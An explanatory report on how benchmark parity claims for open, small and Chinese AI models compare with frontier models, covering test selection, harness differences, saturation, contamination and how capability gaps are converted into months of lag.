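# Benchmark parity claims for open and small AI models, and what they have led labs and governments to believe

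## What is a parity claim, and what is a capability gap?

A parity claim is a statement that an AI model equals or beats a leading model on one or more named tests. Developers often make such claims about their open models, which anyone can download, and their small models, which cost less to run. A capability gap is the difference in overall ability between two models or groups of models, and it can remain wide even when a parity claim is accurate.

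DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V4 Pro in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), compared the model's scores with those of leading American models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, then ran its own tests. CAISI (2026) interpreted DeepSeek's figures as showing that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model about eight months old. DeepSeek's report estimated from reasoning tests that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", and DeepSeek never claimed a two-month gap.

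DeepSeek and CAISI could disagree even if both measured well. On a science test that both ran, DeepSeek measured a score of 90.1% and CAISI measured 90%. The larger differences appeared on tests absent from DeepSeek's report, including a private software engineering test that CAISI built. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

### Terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond, the science test just mentioned, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. A *score* is a model's result on a benchmark, usually the percentage of tasks it solved. Some scores are ratings like those of chess players. For example, DeepSeek used 114 problems from past contests to estimate V4 Pro's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, at 3206.

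The *frontier* is the set of the most capable models publicly available on a given date. It can move within a day. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the day before V4 Pro came out, so DeepSeek's table compared V4 Pro with a model that was no longer OpenAI's best. The definition leaves out unreleased models, and the research group Epoch AI points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable ones.

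An *open-weight model*, such as V4 Pro, is one whose weights (the numerical parameters it learns in training) anyone can download and run. A *closed model*, such as GPT-5.5, is available only through its developer's service or licensed partners. "Open" covers a range of licences, and Epoch AI's records distinguish weights that allow unrestricted use from those that carry restrictions or ban commercial use.

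A *self-reported score* is one that the model's own developer measured and published. In an *independent evaluation*, someone else tests the model. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, V4 Pro's self-reported score was 80.6%, and CAISI's independent evaluation gave 74%. Compilations of results can make it unclear which kind of score they contain. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that about 70% of the scores in its data for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, came from developers' own reports.

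Some of the difference between 80.6% and 74% probably comes from the *harness*, which is the software, prompts, tools and token budget a tester uses to run a model. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) DeepSeek gave V4 Pro a command line, a file editor and up to 500 steps. CAISI used a standard agent program and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens, and it notes that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for such reasons. A common harness makes models easier to compare, but it may not get the best performance from any of them. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that CAISI's simple set-up leaves out the richer harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that developers train their models to use.

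*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model, V4, to reproduce their behaviour. A developer can also distil a competitor's model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation among the reasons a leading lab's advances do not stay secret.

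### The parts of a parity claim

The *narrow reading* of a parity claim covers only a specific model, comparison model, test, set of settings and date. Read this way, one of DeepSeek's comparisons means that in April 2026, V4 Pro solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified at maximum reasoning effort in DeepSeek's own harness, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort.

Each part can decide the result, including the settings. One setting, reasoning effort, controls how much working a model writes out before it answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, V4 Pro scored 37.7% at maximum effort and 7.7% with the working switched off, while Opus 4.6 scored 40.0%. V4 Pro in its quick mode is therefore far behind Opus 4.6 on those questions, although V4 Pro's weights are the same in both modes.

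The choice of test matters just as much, even within a developer's own table of results. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 93.5% to 88.8% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but lost by 83.5 to 92.9 on a test of finding information in very long texts.

The scores that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published for its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026 show why the choice of comparison model matters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted how often K3 beat each of three American models on the same 35 benchmarks. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The claim that K3 "beats a leading American model on most tests" is therefore true if the comparison is with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but false if it is with Fable 5.

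A parity claim can go out of date within a month. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was on a par with Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of many tests when its weights were published on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368 on that index, and K3.1 Pro, which had not changed, was at 337.

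The *broad reading* repeats a claim as if it were about overall ability, usually because details have been left out. Without the settings, DeepSeek's comparison becomes "V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified", which is still a fair summary. If the test is left out too, it becomes "V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6", which DeepSeek's own table contradicts. If the comparison model and the date are also left out, it becomes "open models have caught up".

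Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, a word that doesn't specify how close the two models were. Fortune (2026) reported the launch under a headline that placed Chinese AI around Fable's level, extending a claim about one model to a country's industry.

Admissions of a gap can broaden in the same way when others quote them. DeepSeek's admitted gap of "3 to 6 months" comes from a paragraph about reasoning benchmarks, where V4 Pro had beaten GPT-5.2 and fallen slightly short of GPT-5.4. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, quoted the phrase as an admission about V4 as a whole.

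A capability gap is harder to establish than a parity claim, because nobody can observe overall ability directly. Testers infer it from many benchmarks, and the answer depends on which ones they include. CAISI combined its results into one scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take about 28. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would be expected to succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. But the same evaluation also supports a parity claim, because V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

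### Open, Chinese and small

People who speak of "the gap" may mean different comparisons. One is between open-weight and closed models, a gap that Epoch AI put at an average of four months between January and May 2026. Another is between Chinese and American models, whether open or closed, which CAISI put at eight months. The two estimates also rest on different tests and methods, so subtracting one from the other reveals nothing about China.

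The remaining comparison is between small models and large ones. DeepSeek sells a smaller version of V4, called Flash, with 284 billion parameters to Pro's 1.6 trillion. At maximum effort, Flash came close to Pro on LiveCodeBench, scoring 91.6% against 93.5%, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of plain facts, it scored 34.1% against Pro's 57.9%. DeepSeek expected this gap because a model with more parameters retains more knowledge. "Small" can also mean small enough to run on a home computer, which Flash is not. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

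In 2026 the most capable closed models are American and the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing the best open model with the best closed one also means comparing a Chinese model with an American one. The Tom's Hardware headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a single number for both comparisons. Brand and Lambert restated CAISI's finding about Chinese models as a finding that open models lag behind the American frontier. Treating the two comparisons as one does little harm while China's best model is open.

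The open–closed gap would become a misleading measure of China's distance from the frontier if companies changed which models they release openly. If a Chinese developer kept its strongest model closed, the gap would overstate that distance. If an American company released a strong open model, the gap would narrow without any progress in China. Both are plausible, since Alibaba already offers some of its Qwen models only through its own service, and OpenAI and Amazon have both published open weights. Among open-weight models, China was about three months ahead of the United States on 3 December 2026, according to Raschka's figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, had reached a level that the closed frontier first reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, the figure was 177 days.

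The difference between the two gaps has also changed over time. When *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models, the results hardly changed for dates since July 2024, when the American company Meta released its open-weight Llama 3.1. For earlier dates, the Chinese-only gap was notably larger.

Both open and closed models can be large or small. Kimi K3 is open and, according to Fortune, has 2.7 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model available at its release. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller, closed model. The larger model in a family does not always score higher. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that an updated V4 Flash, dated 31 July, scored 50 on a composite index, while the larger V4 Pro scored 44.

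CAISI's wording shows how to keep the comparisons separate. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, and in the same sentence placed it behind the US frontier. CAISI described an earlier model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, as the most capable from any Chinese developer, and distinguished the Chinese frontier from the worldwide open-weight frontier.

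### Why the size of the gap matters

Forecasters use the open–closed gap to estimate when abilities that a few companies now control will be available to anyone. Regulators want the same estimate for dangerous abilities, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This made timing important when UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, jointly tested Kimi K3 after its launch on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the most recent frontier models in cyber skills. The gap between small and large models also matters to regulators, because some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Export officials need the Chinese–American gap as one sign of whether limits on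 chip sales are holding Chinese developers back.

For companies, the gap matters because of price. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that open models will stay close enough to the frontier, at a fraction of the cost, to destroy the leading labs' profit margins. They say Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own composite of benchmarks. They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it and largely because they consider benchmarks an imperfect proxy for real work.

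## How can a model match the frontier on one test and trail it overall?

A model's score on a test reflects both its general ability and how well the test suits it. A model that trails overall can therefore match a frontier model on a test that suits it unusually well. Some of these matches happen by luck. Developers produce others, deliberately or not, through the results they publish, the way they run the tests and the data they train on.

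### Choice of tests

A simple statistical model shows how much luck and selection can contribute to a match on one test. It treats a score as the sum of an AI model's general ability, which is the same on every test, and a part that varies by test. The idea comes from factor analysis, which psychologists developed to separate a common ability from whatever is peculiar to each exam question. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to AI by treating benchmarks as the questions and AI models as the people answering them.

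Let *D* be the trailing model's deficit in general ability. Assume that the difference between the two models' test-specific parts follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of σ. The trailing model matches or beats the frontier model whenever this difference favours it by at least *D*. The probability of this on any one test is 1 − Φ(*D*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

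If *D* equals σ, the trailing model has a 0.16 probability of matching the frontier model on any one test. It loses about five comparisons in six, so anyone who saw all the results would see that it trails. But on 12 independent tests, the probability that it matches the frontier model at least once is 1 − 0.841¹², or 0.87. On 35 tests, it would match on 5 or 6 on average.

| Deficit *D* | Chance of a match on one test | Chance of at least one match in 12 | Average matches in 35 |
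|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal models) | 0.50 | over 0.99 | 17.5 |
| 0.5σ | 0.31 | 0.99 | 10.8 |
| σ | 0.16 | 0.87 | 5.6 |
| 2σ | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.8 |

A developer who ran 12 tests and announced only the best result could thus truthfully claim parity on one test about seven times in eight.

These figures change if the test-specific differences are correlated. Three coding benchmarks tend to favour the same model, so they provide fewer chances of a lucky match than three unrelated tests. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one match in 12 tests falls from 0.87 to 0.57. With perfect correlation, the 12 tests amount to one, and the chance is 0.16 again. The average number of matches in 35 tests stays between 5 and 6 whatever the correlation, but correlation makes very high and very low counts more likely. A trailing model would almost never match on 12 or more of the 35 if the tests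 were independent, but would do so about one time in six with a correlation of 0.5. A long list of matches is therefore weaker evidence if most of the tests measure similar skills.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* searched real scores for the combinations of benchmarks that best summarise the data. It found one general component that accounted for about half of the variation. A second, much smaller component was high for models that did well at operating computers and poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. Several of Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it, and GPT-5 and versions of GPT-4o were at the other. This second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but if it is real, two models of equal general ability could swap ranks when a developer replaces computer-use tests with mathematics tests.

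Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten models adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on people, and the results were much less even. In one condition of a memory game with hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when a text description accompanied them. Even a model near the frontier can have large weaknesses that the usual benchmarks miss.

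The general factor may not be a pure measure of ability either. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. A method that accounted separately for size was better at predicting scores on unfamiliar tests than one that did not.

Developers choose which existing tests to report, and outside evaluators may choose different ones. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's table, but it scored 32.2% in a British–American evaluation of cyber skills, where top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

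### Choice of version

A developer can also run several versions of its model on the same test and choose which score to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question, and the votes are turned into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

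To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was noise. Publishing only the higher score would still have moved the model up four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though noise could explain part of that difference too. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

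The bias grows with the number of attempts. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score, on average, about 20 points above its true level. If the versions differ, their scores will vary more, and the winner will tend to be the one whose style Arena's voters like.

### Comparison model, settings and harness

A model's deficit is smaller when it is compared with a weaker rival. In the simple model above, replacing the best frontier model with an older one that is only half as far ahead raises the chance of a match on one test from 0.16 to 0.31. Developers may use an older model without intending to make the comparison easier, as with V4 Pro, which came out a day after GPT-5.5.

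Scores also depend on the version of the test. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, and its maintainers repaired some of them between versions 2.0 and 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the average success rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80% after the repair. On another task it fell from 53% to 37%, because the old version had given credit for wrong answers. Comparing one model's score on version 2.0 with another's on 2.1 would partly measure the repairs.

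Changing the harness can raise a model's score by as much as the differences that parity claims rest on. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an automated process that improved a harness for GPT-5.4 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Without any change to the models, the improved harness then raised other models' scores in all five configurations tried. The gains were 2.3 to 10.1 percentage points, or two to nine extra tasks.

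These effects can inflate closed models' scores too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out by acting in them. OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, stated that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that did not mention the harness. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives that figure for an adapted set-up and 62.7% for the standard one in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its figures for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, were 100% and 70.3%, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026.

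In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so earlier work remains usable. It also cost less for GPT-6 Astra, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had argued for such a set-up before Astra. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, according to The Decoder. OpenAI attributed the low score partly to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations, and its own products work that way. ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

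The adapted score is a better guide to what OpenAI's customers can get from the model, while the standard score is better for comparing companies. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's adapted score of 99.9% with an open model's score from the standard set-up would overstate Astra's lead by 37 points.

Scoring rules can also make a closed model look worse. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests whether models can make scientific programs run faster. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4% when three tasks lost to refusals counted as failures, and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. If a second Claude model had done those three tasks instead, the total would have been 65.2%. An open model that scored 62% would beat Opus 5.5 only under the first rule.

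### Saturation

A test is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that real differences in ability no longer show. This is easiest to see with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose one model's odds of answering each question correctly are 14 times another's. That is slightly more than GPT-5.5's advantage over DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which works out at about 12.5 times from CAISI's measurements.

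On an easy test, the weaker model gets 97% of the questions right, so its odds of a correct answer are 97 to 3, or about 32. The stronger model's odds are 14 times that, about 453, so it scores 99.8%. On a hard test, the weaker model gets 30% right, so its odds are 0.43. The stronger model's odds are again 14 times that, about 6, so it scores 86%. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but the scores differ by less than 3 points on the easy test and by 56 on the hard one.

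Noise can easily hide a gap of 3 points. If each test has 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points on the easy test, so the result is consistent with a tie. On the hard test it is about 6 points, far less than the gap there. The tie at 96% between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on a 2024 mathematics competition is an example. Given their difference in overall ability, GPT-5.5 should lead there by less than 4 points, which luck or a flawed question could erase.

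Saturation is common among well-known benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the top five models' scores on each of 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29. Tests with more questions separated the models better. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, though age alone predicted saturation only weakly. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four private tests, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

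The figure of 29 depends on a debatable choice about how to estimate noise. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so they treated a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. This stopped a few very large tests from dominating the results, but it also made large tests look noisier than they are. They sorted the benchmarks into five saturation categories, and only 18% stayed in the same category when they used the full number of questions instead. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed little, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

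Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers design a benchmark to separate the models of the day, developers improve on it until it saturates, and everyone then loses interest. This cycle benefits trailing developers, who can reach the ceiling of last year's tests and truthfully report that their model matches the frontier on them.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers. The standard check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops.

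Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, compared models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with their accuracy on similar new problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and checked that these were no harder than the originals. In 15 minutes, human solvers completed an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on them. Frontier models showed little or no drop.

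Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But memorisation didn't explain most of their performance. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did 6% worse on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model with over 25 times its parameters.

A re-test like this cannot show exactly what caused a drop, because outsiders rarely know what a model trained on. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers trained small models on data that included copies of MATH, a harder mathematics test. A single copy brought the error below the lowest level that the usual projections allow for clean training, however much computing power is used. The advantage depended on the length of the solutions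 and on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers, and further training on fresh data weakened it. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may be quite different in frontier models.

A newer study, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), tested four much larger open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions and answers from the same test, though none of these were in the prompt. The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced both the whole question and the reference answer. It then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

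| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. It had reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. The adjusted score understates ERNIE's ability, because the model could surely have solved some of the leaked questions without seeing them first. Its HumanEval score drops from 100% to under 4%, which is not a believable estimate of its programming ability. The study is strong evidence that ERNIE's original lead was unreliable, but weaker evidence that it is the worst of the four. DeepSeek and Tencent lost less than 2 points each, so contamination on this scale is not universal among Chinese open models. However,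 the method detects only word-for-word recall, so it could miss a model trained on paraphrases.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two open models as agents on 89 software tasks and on altered versions with changed requirements or starting code. On the altered versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. The comparison also included no closed models, so it cannot show whether open models depend more on familiar tasks than closed ones do.

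More direct evidence came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where hidden tests check each solution. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four of the exact ranges that the hidden test checks, which would be hard to guess. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, K3. An automatic judge produced these counts and may have mistaken some good guesses for recall.

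### Training aimed at the tested skills

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on tasks that resemble the benchmark's questions, without using the questions themselves. The model does get better at those tasks, but the improvement may not extend far beyond them, because training favours whatever works on the training examples. If every example is a short, self-contained program, the model gets no practice from them at finding its way around a large software project.

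Singh and colleagues showed the effect with data from Chatbot Arena. They gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model the same amount of further training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples coming from Arena. They then compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult Arena questions, using another AI model as the judge. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%, which is parity with Llama. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% in the same order, so the extra Arena data brought no improvement there.

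*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined seven public models that developers had tuned for SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. On four other coding benchmarks, tuning was associated with a lower score in 18 comparisons and a higher one in 10. Each comparison used a single run, and chance could easily produce a split like that. The result is stronger evidence that tuning failed to improve other coding skills than that it damaged them.

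Gains spread to new tasks when the training tasks share enough with them. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) describes coding agents that were trained on different kinds of work and then tested on easier SWE-bench problems. Training on single-script programming problems hardly helped. Training on writing documentation, a simple task, worked better because the agent had to explore a whole software project. More complex training tasks and longer examples also led to more transfer. How narrow the gains are therefore depends on the training tasks, which a developer can design to build broad ability.

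Distillation has the same limits. Developers train the student model only on the teacher's answers to prompts they chose, so it learns most about those kinds of task. Researchers who trained open models to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 found that the copies learned its style much more readily than its knowledge. A small student can also store fewer facts, the weakness already seen in DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

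### How much a narrow score reveals

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that narrow scores still carry a good deal of information, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so someone who knows only a model's mathematics score can make a fair guess at its coding score.

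A correlation of 0.73 between tests still leaves plenty of room for isolated matches. In a simple model where each score combines general ability with a test-specific part, that correlation implies that general ability accounts for roughly 73% of the variation in scores on a test and the test-specific part for the other 27%. The difference between two models' test-specific parts then has a standard deviation, σ, of about 0.86 times that of general ability. A model could trail the leader by σ in general ability, a large gap within the group, and still match it on about one test in six.

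The strength of a match as evidence of equality depends on how the test was chosen. Suppose an outsider picks one test at random and the challenger matches the frontier model. The probability of that result is 0.50 if the two are equal and 0.16 if the challenger trails by σ, so a match is about three times as likely if they are equal. If the developer instead ran 12 independent tests and published the best, a match is almost certain if the models are equal and has a probability of 0.87 if the challenger trails. The ratio is then only 1.1, which makes the match nearly worthless as evidence. Reporting every result from a set of tests chosen in advance avoids this problem, because lucky and unlucky results tend to cancel out.

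The correlation may also overstate how well scores on one test predict scores on another among current rivals. Epoch AI notes that some benchmarks cover models from many years, and a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. Models released within a few months of each other are closer in ability, so their ranking is more likely to differ from test to test.

Epoch AI's study of benchmark components gives two possible explanations for why scores on different tests rise together. There may be a single underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or there may be many separate abilities that leading developers pay to improve at the same time because their customers want all of them. Epoch AI treats the distinctive profile of the Claude models as slight evidence for the second. If the second explanation is correct, the correlation partly reflects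 how the leading companies spend their money. A developer with a smaller budget might train mainly for the tests that attract attention, and its scores on those tests would then be a weaker guide to its other abilities than past correlations suggest.

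## How is a gap turned into months, and why do the estimates disagree?

Combining many tests gives a fairer comparison than a match on one test, but the combined score is on an artificial scale, and few people know what a difference of 8 or 460 points means. Analysts often convert the gap into time by asking how long ago the best models scored what the trailing model scores now. Their answers depend on which tests they use, how they combine the scores and how close two models must be to count as equal. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the estimated lag is about two months or about eight, depending on these choices.

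### Looking backward and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. This is R1's *backward-looking lag*, the time since the frontier first reached the trailing model's level. The *forward-looking lag* is the time open models will need to match the current frontier model, which nobody could know for o1-preview until R1 appeared.

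The two lags are equal only if the trailing developers cover the next stretch as fast as the leaders did. A developer whose best model is eight months behind today's frontier will need more than eight months to reach it if its models improve more slowly than the leaders' did.

The R1 example comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong. The study dates each gap by the release of the open model that closed it. Dating gaps by the closed model's release would create a bias that always makes recent gaps look short. Any gap that opened three months ago and has already closed lasted less than three months, while longer ones are still open and so are left out of the average.

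A backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until the next release, so a model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days on 3 December 2026 had been 64 days when its weights came out, as Raschka found. If open developers release a new leading model every 90 days, and each is 60 days behind when it appears, the lag climbs from 60 to 150 days before the next release resets it, and averages 105 days. Some analysts report the release-day lag and others average the lag over every day. Averaging can add weeks to the estimate for the same models.

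### CAISI's rating

CAISI's method borrows from *item response theory* (IRT), which exam boards use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its version gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

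A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ, and the chance approaches 100% as θ rises further above δ. The odds of success are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ, so a single number describes how far one model is ahead on every task.

CAISI starts with a table of which models solved which tasks, then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit those results. It gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It then converts the abilities to chess-style ratings. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI said that a 400-point increase on this kind of scale means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task.

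GPT-5.5 was rated 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points. Dividing 460 by 400 gives 1.15, and 10 to the power of 1.15 is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. CAISI's rounded figure, a tripling of the odds per 200 points, implies 12.5 times.

CAISI turns ratings into months by plotting those of the best American and Chinese models against release date and fitting a trend line to each group. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead. V4 Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, its closest match.

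If GPT-5 has the same rating as V4 Pro, the frontier rose about 460 points in those eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's rating corresponds to about two weeks, so random noise cannot explain why other analysts put the lag at two months.

The pace was far from steady, though. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 999 in February 2026, so the frontier gained about 200 points in the first six months and about 260 in the next two and a half. A 200-point gap could equal six months at the earlier pace and two at the later one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that Chinese models had fewer months to make up than before, "but the months are denser now". The lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same or even grows.

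### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also uses a method based on IRT but applies it to whole benchmark scores instead of individual tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which measures how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model with capability *C* should score σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

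A benchmark's slope affects how large a capability gap a difference in scores implies. Suppose two models score 50% and 60% on each of two benchmarks. If the first benchmark's slope is twice the second's, the ten-point difference on the first implies half as large a capability gap. CAISI's simpler formula assumes the same slope for every task.

ECI can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests together. This makes a long history possible, but the data are uneven. For 14 mostly older benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, Epoch AI relies on scores that developers reported. It also rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing earns zero. On a test with four options, 62.5% becomes 50%.

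The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI cautions that only differences between scores are meaningful. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. On that basis, a model that leads by 8 points can handle tasks about three times as long.

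In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The average gap in capability was 7 points. Epoch's next estimate, for January to May 2026, was four months and 8 points. Four months is well inside the earlier interval, so the two estimates are weak evidence that the gap was growing.

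Both estimates depend heavily on what counts as catching up. In Epoch AI's data for 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April, has an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to exceed that score, reaching 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so the lag is five months if any higher score counts as a lead. But if a difference of less than 3 points counts as a tie, the first model ahead was Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 155.3 on 5 February 2026, and the lag is only two and a half months.

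Epoch AI settles ties by resampling its benchmark scores many times and refitting the index each time. It counts an open model as caught up if the model beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these trials. Requiring a strictly higher score instead would lengthen the average lag from four months to six.

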